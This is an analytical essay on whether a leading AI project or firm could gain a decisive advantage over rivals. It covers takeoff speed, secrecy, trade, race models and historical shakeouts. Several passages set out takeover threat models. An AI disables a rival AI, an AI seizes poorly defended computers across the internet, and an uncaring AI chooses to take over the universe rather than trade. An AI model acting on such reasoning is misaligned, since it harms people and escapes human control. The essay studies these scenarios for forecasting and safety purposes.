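Bostrom used this kind of reasoning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to argue that one AI project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for it to dominate the world. He compared how long takeoff lasts with how far apart in time rival projects are likely to be. If projects are six months apart and takeoff lasts a week, the first project will finish before the second has started. If takeoff lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and perhaps none will get far ahead. A takeoff that lasts months or a few years could go either way.

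Bostrom thought that even this middle case could favour the leader. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the chapter on takeoff in his book, describes what he called the crossover, the point at which the AI itself provides most of the inputs to its further improvement and progress speeds up. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of the following chapter, he argued that this acceleration makes a decisive advantage more likely even if takeoff is not fast.

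Suppose that capability doubles every year before the crossover and every month after it, and that the follower is four months behind. When the leader reaches the crossover, it is 1.26 times as capable as the follower. By the time the follower gets there, the leader has doubled its capability four times and is 16 times as capable. If both then keep doubling every month, the leader stays 16 times as capable. The gap grows further only if progress continues to accelerate or the leader holds the follower back.

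A stronger claim has since become common. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that once AI does all AI research, the pace of progress depends only on the best available AI. Whoever reaches that point first, even by a small margin, could then build an insurmountable lead. This argument leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and it holds only if the follower reaches the same point too late to catch up.

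The length of takeoff may matter less than Bostrom's comparison suggests. In *The polarity problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider two AIs that need equally long for takeoff but start at different times. The first can disable the second if its attack takes less time than the second's delay plus the time the second needs to prepare its defence. The length of takeoff does not affect this condition because it is the same for both AIs. If the second AI starts two months later and needs half a month to prepare its defence, a three-month attack comes too late, whether takeoff lasts a week or five years. A fast takeoff can still help the leader indirectly, for instance by producing an AI that can attack faster.

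Other critics doubt that large gaps will appear. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and that its private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion against China's $9.3 billion. These advantages did not produce a lasting gap in capability. This is good evidence that money and chips have not been enough so far, but weaker evidence about what would happen after a crossover, since AI did little of the research in 2024. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI may improve so continuously that no single step gives anyone a decisive advantage.

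### Kokotajlo's case for a gradual takeoff

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that continuous improvement would not rule out a decisive advantage. He accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's description of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, but still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would be able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

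He began with military history, arguing that in the 1860s one new ironclad steamship could have beaten a whole fleet of the ships that were the world's best a decade earlier. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years before, and gave the example of Germany in 1939 against the world of 1910. One reader objected that the German army would have run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied it. Afghanistan is another difficulty for his claim, because the United States invaded a country whose serious weapons dated mostly from the 1980s and still suffered a political defeat.

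Kokotajlo reasoned that if a 30-year lead was enough during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when everything moves 10 to 100 times faster. Leads of that length are common in technology. The Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb, even though it had spies inside the American project.

In a simple model by Kokotajlo, a leading project can extend its lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. He proposed it in reply to the usual objection that no project could innovate that fast. Each project discovers ideas and decides whether to publish them or keep them secret. Everyone can use the published ideas, so the project with the most secret ideas has the most ideas overall. If the public pool contains 1,000 ideas, a leader with 100 secret ones can use 1,100, and a rival with 50 can use 1,050.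 If having more ideas makes research faster, the leader's advantage in ideas grows.

A lead in time becomes a gap in capability only if the leader can keep its advances secret. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because people and institutions would remain much the same while research sped up. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but he thought secrets leak far more easily from an entire economy than from one AI project.

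In his scenario, the leading companies stop publishing and one of them is a year ahead of the next. Leaks and sales later reduce this lead to six months, which he compared to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months corresponds to only 5 to 50 years. Most of that range is below his 30-year threshold, so the scenario requires either faster progress or a longer lead.

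### The objection about selling

Many replies to Kokotajlo's post challenged the idea that a project could hoard its technology for years. Like UberTool, such a project would give up the revenue that pays for more research and would eventually fall behind in computing power.

Kokotajlo answered that this is true only in the long run. AI companies often survive for years on money from investors or a parent company, and he pointed out that DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year. But if growth is rapid and other companies are getting rich by selling AI, an investor who could afford to fund the leading project one year may be comparatively poor three years later. Kokotajlo considered this plausible and suggested that a government could avoid the problem by taxing the growing economy to fund a secret project.

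A company can also sell access to its technology while keeping most of its methods secret, despite distillation. Google sells the use of its search engine without revealing how it ranks results, and AI developers do the same with closed models. This weakens the objection considerably, at least for products that a company can run on its own computers.

Kokotajlo also considered whether the followers could share their research and deny it to the leader. He thought such a coalition would be hard to organise, since AI progress depends heavily on a few talented people talking to each other. A critic replied that if computing power, energy and data matter more than these conversations, a coalition could look much like today's world economy, in which companies trade without anyone needing to control the whole.

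### The mistake Kokotajlo found

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo wrote that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in clock time. He came to see this as his main error, and none of the objections above had identified it.

Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 a year. The leader is three years ahead. Progress then becomes ten times as fast, so the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, mostly from public research. Even if the leader's advantage has grown by 100 secret ideas to 400, its lead is now less than five months. To stay three years ahead, it would need an advantage of 3,000 ideas.

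Kokotajlo explained this by comparing competing projects to two identical cars joining a motorway. If one enters the slip road three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they remain three seconds apart. The same happens with projects if each keeps all its ideas secret. But the leading project might make only 10% of the discoveries it uses. The other 90% help both projects equally, like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between the cars then grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks greatly.

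His original argument depended on the lead staying at 0.3 to 3 years while progress sped up. He now thought that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. In a reply to a reader, he said the argument now led to nearly the opposite conclusion, because a widely distributed takeoff automatically works against a decisive advantage.

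Gan's model illustrates the same effect. Two countries pause their AI research, which freezes the capability gap between them, but both continue to add chips. If the follower secretly resumes research at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it resumes after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because the added chips let it do research faster.

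Kokotajlo still believed that the lead needed for a decisive advantage shrinks as progress speeds up, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common. He also thought a company that did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain such an advantage, because much less of its progress would depend on research done by others. Christiano agreed that a major country could plausibly pull ahead and win a war, but doubted that a company could.

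A reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the size of the lead in ideas, regardless of its length in time. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and admitted that his model was "a bit janky". The question matters because a secret weapon is just as dangerous when a rival is five months from building it as when the rival is three years away, provided that the leader can use it within those five months. But more secret ideas don't necessarily mean a larger ratio between the two sides' capabilities. If both sides have ten times as many ideas as before, the difference between them is ten times as large, but the ratio is the same.

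### When an economic lead compounds

A technological lead can also grow through economic gains. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines competition between two economies once AI can fully replace human workers. It defines a decisive economic advantage as one in which the leader's gains produce further gains, so that the income gap widens and the follower can't restore the balance in time. This definition concerns how the gap changes and, unlike Bostrom's, does not require the leader to be able to dominate anyone.

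Three mechanisms can make the lead compound in Sytsma's model:

- **Self-reinforcing technology.** Better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can.
- **A deployment flywheel.** Wider use of AI produces experience and data that improve the technology, and better technology leads to wider use.
- **Reinvestment in hardware.** Higher income pays for more chips and data centres, which allow more use of AI, better technology and still higher income.

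The flywheel can widen a lead even if the follower steadily copies the leader's technology. Suppose the gaps in technology and in use would each close by 20% a year if left alone, but each also adds to the other. Under Sytsma's condition, both gaps grow if the rates at which they add to each other, multiplied together, exceed the rates at which they close, multiplied together. If each gap adds 10% of its size to the other every year, 0.1 × 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 0.2, so both gaps shrink. If each adds 30%, 0.3 × 0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.2, so both grow.

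A hardware shortage limits how quickly one advance leads to the next, but it can also protect the leader. If the leader and its competitor both need more data centres, the richer firm can build more. Slow investment only delays the result, because it doesn't change whether the technology gap is growing.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different assumptions. About four-fifths produced a widening gap, and about half reached a hundredfold difference in income within 20 years. Self-reinforcing technology was present in 96% of these extreme cases. Hardware reinvestment produced another 80 cases, and the flywheel alone produced two.

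These shares reflect the chosen assumptions more than the likely future. Sytsma varied the self-reinforcement of technology evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so in about five-eighths of the simulations he assumed that a technology gap would reinforce itself, which always leads to divergence in his model. More than half of the other simulations converged. He set the upper end of the range by assuming that a quarter of the speedup from automated research would stay with the leader after copying, but he had no measurement to support that figure. Many of the widening gaps were also modest. In the runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader's income was on average about 30% higher after 20 years.

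The follower can restore balance if copying, falling returns from wider use and its own investment close the gaps faster than the mechanisms widen them. Sytsma also tested two deliberate responses, starting when the leader's income reached five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to chips and slows both its research and its construction of data centres. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The strongest versions prevented a hundredfold gap in the following shares of cases that would otherwise have reached one:

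| Response | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Acting earlier helped more than using more force. When technology was self-reinforcing, strong denial worked in about a quarter of cases if it began early enough. The success rate was high without self-reinforcement, but that result is based on only about 80 simulated cases.

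The results do not transfer directly to companies. A company can't impose export controls on a rival, and a company that has fallen behind can rent chips or raise money from investors who expect it to recover. Its future hardware therefore depends less on its present income, which weakens the reinvestment mechanism. A company whose customers supply useful data may still benefit from the flywheel.

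In Sytsma's equations, gaps can also grow without limit, because the follower closes the same share of the gap each year however large it becomes. He notes that if catching up got easier as the gap widened, such a gap could instead level off at a very large but finite size.

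## Whether a large gap drives rivals out

A company far behind the leader may close, sell itself, move into another market or carry on with a few loyal customers, so the number of survivors depends partly on which of these outcomes count as survival.

### What counts as survival

Suppose five companies train AI models and one gets far ahead. The leader buys the second company for $50 billion, keeps its staff and goes on selling its model under the old name. The second company has not survived if survival means continuing as an independent competitor. Its shareholders have done very well and its customers may notice no change, but those customers can no longer use competition between the two companies to get better terms.

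The third company stops training models and pays to use the leader's model in a legal assistant it sells to lawyers. It still competes with other makers of legal software and may earn more than before. But it no longer competes in AI models, and the leader can raise its price, end the licence or start selling a legal assistant too. The third company has survived in one market and left another, so anyone counting survivors has to specify the market.

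An investment fund might own a tenth of each of an industry's five companies. If the leader takes all the others' business and the industry's total value stays the same, the fund's holdings are worth as much as before, even though only one company still has customers. Alternatively, all five companies may survive but compete less than their number suggests, because their common owners discourage them from undercutting one another.

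### Hanson's list of factors

Hanson's November 2008 post *Friendliness Factors* asks what makes the best firm in a round of competition much better than the second best, the average or the worst. It lists fifteen influences, and Yudkowsky suggested more in the comments. The table groups the main ones by whether they widen or narrow the gap, and marks Yudkowsky's with (Y).

| | Push competitors apart | Hold competitors together |
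|---|---|---|
| Technology | A few crucial design choices; long or costly work before the results count; very different designs (Y); recursivity (Y) | Firms that need inputs from each other |
| Information | Legal barriers to sharing | Leaks; shared standards; shared values (Y) |
| Markets | Unequal resources; wins that make later wins easier; resources that are cheap to seize and defend; customers who are sensitive to quality | Many separate niches |
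| Rules and agreements | | Antitrust law; firms that own shares in each other; binding promises to split the proceeds (Y) |

Hanson called a design "lumpy" if its quality depends on a few crucial choices. Suppose each firm has an even chance of getting any choice right. If one choice is worth 100 points, half the firms score 100 and the other half score nothing. If a hundred choices are worth a point each, about 95% of firms score between 40 and 60. Much of Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky is about which case AI resembles. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter most, and put even more weight on recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

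Leaks and shared standards strengthen each other. A stolen plan for an engine part is of little use if the part fits only the owner's engine. Yudkowsky added that competitors share more if they have similar values and think of success as a matter of degree. Engelbart could show other scientists his computer mouse because he wasn't racing them to a prize.

With more competitors, one firm is less likely to be alone at the front, but a typical firm is more likely to be far behind. If each firm's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the better of two firms leads the other by 33 points on average. With nine firms, the best is on average only 10 points ahead of the second but 40 points above the mean.

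Most of these factors affect how large the gap becomes. The market factors matter most for what happens afterwards, because they determine how many customers a weaker product loses. Suppose that the ratio of two firms' sales equals the ratio of their quality raised to some power, and that a higher power means more sensitive customers. The market yields $10 billion a year after running costs, and each firm has to spend $3 billion a year on development:

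| Leader's quality relative to the follower's | Power | Follower's share | Follower's income before development costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 times | 1 | 44% | $4.4 billion |
| 1.26 times | 10 | 9% | $0.9 billion |
| 16 times | 1 | 6% | $0.6 billion |
| 16 times | 0.25 | 33% | $3.3 billion |

The follower covers its costs in the first and last cases. A firm can therefore fail over a small gap if its customers all want the best product, or survive with a product a sixteenth as good if its customers hardly care about quality. For example, a bank may pay a lot for a slightly better model to detect fraud, but a shop that wants to sort its email may not.

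A follower can also protect itself by finding a niche where it is the best. A commenter on Hanson's post objected that the list describes firms as if they were all competing at the same thing, when firms usually try to differentiate themselves from their competitors. This is a good objection to treating capability as a single number. But a niche protects a firm only while the leader finds it unprofitable to enter, and a leader whose AI can cheaply learn any trade may enter many niches.

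Network effects, which make people prefer the product that others already use, make it harder to displace a leader that has most of the users. But they also protect an established company whose technology has fallen behind, because its customers would lose contact with one another if they left separately.

A firm can also exclude rivals simply by using certain resources. Two firms can't use the same computer at full capacity at the same time, though any number can use the same good design unless patents prevent it. Yudkowsky gave the extreme example of an AI that seizes poorly defended computers across the internet and then defends them against other AIs.

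Rules can limit the damage to rivals if the authorities act in time. Yudkowsky listed the speed of enforcement separately. A merger review that takes a year does little in an industry where a firm can take the lead in three months. Firms that own parts of each other tend to share more information, which keeps the gap between them smaller, but Hanson noted that they may also mind less if one of them wins.

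Hanson gave no weights to his factors, so nobody can add them up into a forecast. He expected leaks to continue to keep competitors close to one another, although the ancestor of today's life seems to have eliminated every other form of life. He advised anyone worried about one competitor dominating to promote the factors that reduce differences, but noted a drawback, since a wider spread of results usually includes a better best result.

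### The case for trade

A firm that is worse at everything can still have something to sell. Suppose that in a month at full capacity, the leader can write 100 programs, prepare 100 data sets, or do any mixture in between. The follower can write only 10 programs or prepare 50 data sets. Each firm needs both programs and data sets, and without trade each divides its capacity equally between the two.

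The follower gives up five data sets for every program it writes, while the leader gives up only one. The follower should therefore prepare data and buy programs. If it specialises completely and sells 20 data sets for 10 programs, both firms gain:

| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 50 programs, 50 data sets | 55 programs, 55 data sets |
| Follower | 5 programs, 25 data sets | 10 programs, 30 data sets |

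The leader writes 65 programs and prepares 35 data sets, then trades 10 of its programs. It gains from the trade even though it is twice as fast at preparing data, because comparative advantage depends on what each side has to give up.

In *Dreams of Autarky* (autarky means self-sufficiency), Hanson (1999) argued that people imagining the future tend to forget how much they depend on trade of this kind. His examples included space colonies that import almost nothing and small factories that can make anything, including copies of themselves. He observed that a self-sufficient colony under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build than one in space, yet hardly anyone wants to build one. Small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but so are small groups that trade, which remain far ahead.

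The same essay describes a "local singularity", in which one small group advances so quickly that it takes over everything. Hanson thought this required a technology with two unusual properties. Progress in it would depend only on advances within the same field, which a small group could keep producing, and great progress in that one field would be enough to dominate the world. He wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology. In Hanson's mailing-list post *Re: Dreams of Autarky* (2000), correspondent Chris Hibbert added that people who hope for these self-sufficient technologies also tend to expect someone to reach the breakthrough far ahead of everyone else.

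Hanson applied the argument to AI in *Shared AI Wins*, one of the posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky. New technologies usually appear in many forms, including some that do not last, such as steam cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes. People then learn which form works best, and competitors settle on similar standards and compete over smaller differences. Hanson expected AI developers to do the same, because a capable AI would need a vast amount of knowledge as well as a good design. He thought a loner who started from nothing would rarely beat a group that shared enough standards to accumulate improvements.

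AI developers have since converged on similar methods and chips, as Hanson expected, but the leading ones do not share their trained models or most of what those models have learned. Shared standards therefore make copying easier without obliging the leader to trade.

### Where the trade argument fails

Comparative advantage gives the follower something to sell, but it doesn't ensure that the follower earns enough to stay in business. In the example, both firms keep the capacity they started with. A real follower has to keep paying for staff, electricity and computers, and may have to compete with the leader for them.

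Suppose a chip produces work worth $5,000 a month when it runs the leader's AI workers, but only $1,000 when it runs the follower's. The leader can copy its AI workers at almost no cost, so it always has a use for another chip and will pay up to $5,000 a month for it. If it had only a few good workers and couldn't copy them, it would soon have enough chips and leave the rest to the follower. The follower can't pay more than $1,000 without losing money, so it gets no chips unless the leader produces so much that another chip would add only $1,000 of work a month, or there are more chips than the leader can buy.

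A follower that already owns chips is in a better position. It can earn up to five times as much by renting them to the leader as by using them itself. Renting them out makes its shareholders rich, but the company stops being an independent competitor.

The leader also has less to gain from trade as the gap widens. In the example, trade increased the leader's output of both goods by 10%. If the leader became ten times as productive at both tasks and the follower stayed the same, the same exchange would increase the leader's output by only 1%. A leader that gained so little might stop trading over a minor dispute, or to keep a secret. In *Seq Rerun Dreams of Autarky*, a reader replies to Hanson that a fast AI surrounded by slower partners would find it far easier to replace them with copies of itself than to bring them up to its speed. An economy could then remain highly interdependent without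 including the original partners.

Hanson argued that the strong would put their own arrangements at risk if they robbed the weak, because the property rights and contracts that protect the weak also keep the peace among the strong. He was writing about AIs and people, but the argument applies to companies as well. This incentive gives a lagging firm some protection against theft, but none against a leader that keeps every contract and outbids everyone.

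### A project that needs no partners

Yudkowsky thought a sufficiently advanced project would not need to depend on others at all. In *Total Nano Domination*, another post in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he noted that Engelbart had to buy his chips from a chip maker and his electricity from a power company. Engelbart couldn't improve either with his own tools, and whatever he paid for also helped his suppliers' other customers. The owner of a self-copying nanotechnology factory would have, in Yudkowsky's phrase, swallowed the supply chain, and improvements anywhere in the chain would speed up the rest.

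But Yudkowsky didn't think self-copying factories alone would give their owner control. The owner would also need designs for weapons or surveillance, which take a lot of engineering. A factory might also copy itself only partly, making 90% or 99% of its own parts but still needing one expensive chip from outside. If 25 countries were racing, then by the time one had a factory that could copy itself completely, the others would probably have factories nearly as good, and their nuclear missiles would still deter an attack. He therefore accepted that nanotechnology might develop gradually without giving any country a sudden advantage.

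He was more worried about a project that could also do its own research. He imagined a race to produce emulations of human brains in a world that already had advanced nanotechnology. One team gets emulated researchers working a day before the other teams do, and these researchers think ten thousand times as fast as people. They use some of their time to speed themselves up further, so they have had at least 27 years of working time when the next team succeeds. The project has everything it needs internally, so it can't be slowed down by suppliers and doesn't have to give partners a share.

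The example depends heavily on having fast computers before the emulations are ready. Yudkowsky agreed that the first emulations would give nobody a special advantage if they ran at a hundredth of human speed. A team could also avoid the race by publishing its methods, but it would have to trust that none of its partners was hiding an improvement.

Hanson questioned whether automation leads to self-sufficiency, since different groups might each automate one stage of production and send parts to one another. Yudkowsky pointed out that ordinary computers do most of their calculations on their own processors, even though sending the work to distant specialists would cost very little. Hanson replied that both computing and manufacturing had had time to adapt to their circumstances, and nobody knew how those would change. Neither argument settles the question, but a single missing input can be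 very important. In the example of the 99% factory, the supplier of the last chip can demand a large share of the profit as long as the owner has no other way to get the chip.

A project that can do without partners could still treat them in different ways. In *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky used Bostrom's word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, which could be a powerful AI or a democratic world government. He called a technology winner-take-all if whoever leads in it tends to end up with the option of creating a singleton. Whoever has that option might leave everyone else alone. Yudkowsky preferred a benevolent singleton to a world of many independent powers, which he feared would waste most of their resources on defending themselves and seizing more.

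He expected no such restraint from an AI that didn't care about people. If it alone had nanotechnology, he gave trading with the rest of the world a value of 10 and taking over the universe a value of 1,000, and said it would choose to take over. These numbers leave out the risk of failing. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, the AI should try whenever its chance of success is above 1%. A company's owners may choose differently, because most people wouldn't risk a comfortable fortune for a small chance at a hundred times as much. The owners would also have to persuade employees to take part and keep governments from stopping them.

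### When competitors expect a fight to the finish

A firm may attack its rivals because it expects them to attack first. In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson warned that people can always describe a new technology as a war, because it can leave some of them better off than others. If they believe that the other side wants total victory and that one side can gain only if the other loses, they will refuse to share, trade or tolerate dissent, and the other side will then have a good reason to do the same.

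In a simple game that illustrates this, two companies each choose to trade or fight. If both trade, each gets 10. If one fights while the other trades, the fighter gets 8 and the trader nothing. If both fight, each gets 3. A company that is sure its rival will trade does best by trading, but if it thinks the chance of the rival fighting is above 40%, it does better by fighting. The two companies can therefore end up in a war that leaves both worse off, and that neither would have started if it had trusted the other.

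Yudkowsky replied that beliefs matter this much only for some technologies, and he described three cases. In the first, progress is smooth enough that nobody can take everything even if all sides keep their advances secret. In the second, one side dominates if the competitors stop sharing, but not if they continue. In the third, jumps are so sharp, or advances so hard to share, that somebody gets the option of taking over whether or not the competitors share. The game above matches his second case. In the third, a side that fights alone might get 1,000 instead of 8, so it would fight even a rival it trusted completely. Yudkowsky put nanotechnology in the second case and AI in the third.

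He also disliked the word "war", since he was describing a property of the technology and not proposing violence. Hanson answered that it makes little difference to the losers whether the winner shoots them or lets them starve. He warned that people who announce a plan to have their AI take over the world could provoke a serious conflict even if the plan would never have worked. He also thought governments had often misjudged which of these races they could win, and had overestimated both the benefit of being first and the harm of being second.

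Many people now describe AI in these terms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that AI development increasingly resembles a winner-take-all contest, in which the first to reach key capabilities captures a disproportionate share of the rewards. This condition is much weaker than Yudkowsky's, because a company can take most of an industry's profits and still leave several rivals in business. But expecting a winner-take-all contest can be dangerous even if the expectation is wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI if they consider falling behind a rival unacceptable.

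### What race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors would give up to be first. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

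In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by *μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes its AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance at

*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

and the teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* at 2, so that differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

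| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. Someone who wants many independent competitors to survive may have to accept a more dangerous race. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

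Knowing about rivals also tends to increase the risk, because a leader that learns the second team is close behind gains a reason to cut its precautions.

This model assumes there will be only one winner, so it can't test whether a large gap drives rivals out. But it does show that the answer matters for safety, because if losing firms could expect to keep a good business, a rival's success would be worth more to them and enmity would be lower. Shared ownership can have the same effect. Suppose each of two companies gives a third of its shares to the other's owners. The owners of company A then hold two-thirds of A and a third of B, so they get half as much if B wins as they would if A won. If they would have got nothing from losing without the share swap, enmity falls from 1 to 0.5.

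A more recent model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. In the model, three companies compete for a commercial prize and would all lose everything in a catastrophe. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With one rule setting the share of computing power that all three could spend on research, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

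Each company races partly because it wants the prize and partly because it ignores the danger its speed creates for the others. When Gan removed the competition for the prize first, more than 90% of the difference in risk disappeared. Removing the two causes in the opposite order attributes a smaller share to competition, and its average share across the two orders is 65%. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

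These figures depend on a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, assumed that the companies spend half their computing power on research, and then set the strength of competition to whatever level would explain that choice. The model therefore can't establish that competition is this strong among real companies. If the same transition takes less than about 13 months, no strength of competition in the model leads companies to spend half their computing power on research.

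Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each immediately published every advance in capability, since nobody could get ahead. The earlier finding that information makes a race more dangerous concerns knowledge of how close a rival is, which gives a company more reason to hurry, rather than access to the rival's discoveries. In practice, as Gan notes, companies publish late and keep some of their research private.

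People who are losing a race may also take more risks than those who are winning. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Hanson had expected something similar in 2008, observing that greater uncertainty helps whoever is behind and hurts whoever is ahead. The experiment was a simplified game, and company managers may act more cautiously than the participants did. But a rival that expects to be driven out has little to lose by taking a risk that could put it back in front.

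## What happened to firms in earlier technological changes

Hanson looked for evidence in the largest changes on record, from the first living things to the Industrial Revolution. Economists have more detailed records of single industries, where they can count the firms year by year.

### Hanson's comparison of past transitions

In June 2008, in *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson argued that the pioneers of each new way of growing gained less of an advantage over everyone else than earlier pioneers had. His most concrete example is the Industrial Revolution. Britain started it but didn't gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained substantially relative to outsiders. Yudkowsky seems to have accepted that neither farming nor industry had a single winner. He asked Hanson how Engelbart differed from the two successful "world takeovers" in history, and said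 he didn't mean farming or industry (Hanson and Yudkowsky).

Hanson suggested three reasons for the trend. One is that fewer generations now pass while the economy doubles. Suppose pioneers keep their advantage for a tenth of a doubling time and grow 1% more than others in each 25-year generation. At Hanson's doubling time for the hunting era, the advantage would last about 900 generations, and pioneers would grow more than 7,000-fold relative to everyone else. In the farming era, it would last fewer than four generations, and they would gain about 4%. In an economy that doubles every 15 years, it would last less than two years.

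Hanson's second reason, which he repeated in the debate with Yudkowsky, is that information had come to leak more easily. People who can learn a new method from its inventors can adopt it and survive. If they can't, the method spreads only as the inventors' descendants replace everyone else. His third reason is trade, since groups that depend on one another find it harder to displace one another. He concluded that the next transition would bring only a moderate amount of inequality.

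He admitted that the first reason depends on how long a generation lasts. If the economy doubled every month and a new generation of AI appeared every day, a doubling would contain 30 generations, almost as many as in the farming era. One reader objected to the second reason, arguing that farming and industrial methods are hard to keep secret, while an AI developer can keep its code on its own servers.

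Farming may not fit the pattern everywhere. Ancient DNA indicates that migrants from the Continent brought farming to Britain about 6,000 years ago and mixed little with the hunters already there. In Germany, the two groups lived side by side and interbred over millennia. The gains from farming may therefore have spread widely among farmers while many hunters got nothing, much as Western Europe shared the gains from industry before most of the world did. We can't tell from this comparison whether a lagging AI developer would be in the position of France or of a country outside Europe.

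Hanson counted perhaps four transitions after the origin of life, and only the last involved firms in the modern sense. In a discussion of a later economic growth model on the forum LessWrong, Brian Holtz objected that two transitions in human history are too few to establish a law. The objection is stronger against Hanson's claim about inequality than against his growth forecast, because he had estimates of output but offered no measure of how unequal each transition was. His inequality claim is therefore a plausible reading of a few cases.

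### Industries that lost many of their firms

Economists call it a shakeout when the number of firms in an industry falls steeply while the industry's output is still growing. The best-known example is the American car industry. Buenstorf and Heinisch (2018), in *Science and industry evolution*, date the start of its shakeout to 1907, the year before Ford introduced the Model T. The number of carmakers fell by 60% within 16 years and kept falling, even though Americans were buying far more cars.

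In *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms*, Klepper and Simons (1997) compared sharp shakeouts in the American car, tyre, television and penicillin industries. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, all four shakeouts were prolonged. Most firms entered early, and early entrants generally came to dominate. The leading firms also produced most of the innovations in both products and manufacturing methods.

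These industries are not typical. Klepper called them "extreme cases" in his workshop slides, *What Do We Know about Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries?* Even so, the shakeouts led to oligopolies, in which a few large firms share the market, rather than to a single winner. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler all survived the shakeout in cars, and Goodyear and Firestone survived the one in tyres.

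To find out whether faster technical change brings earlier shakeouts, Jovanovic and Tse (2006), in *Creative Destruction in Industries*, used the fall in a product's price as a measure of how quickly its technology improved. For some of their products, the figures are:

| Product | Average fall in price per year | Years from the industry's take-off to the middle of its shakeout |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 57% | 8.5 |
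| Streptomycin | 31% | 22 |
| Fluorescent lamps | 21% | 2.5 |
| Televisions | 8% | 8 |
| Zippers | 5% | 38 |
| Tyres | 3% | 21 |
| Electric shavers | 1% | 5.5 |

Shakeouts tended to come sooner where prices fell faster, though streptomycin and electric shavers are large exceptions. In a narrower comparison of eight products, the model by Jovanovic and Tse accounts for about half of the variation in timing. The dates are also uncertain. An earlier study put television's shakeout 33 years after its introduction, which it dated to 1929, but commercial sales began only in 1947.

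Jovanovic and Tse think that firms often leave when their equipment needs replacing. Until then, a struggling firm may as well keep using machines it has already paid for. Faster progress makes machines obsolete sooner, so firms have to decide sooner whether to replace them or leave. They could check the age of equipment for American airlines, where the planes of those that left the business averaged 17 years old, compared with 10.4 years for those that stayed.

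This explains when firms leave better than how many remain. In the model, the share of capacity that firms replace in the first shakeout equals the industry's initial output divided by its output at that time. If output has grown tenfold, firms replace a tenth of the capacity, and new firms may supply some of the replacement. The relationship between price and timing is therefore evidence that faster change makes the first shakeout come sooner, but not that it leaves fewer survivors.

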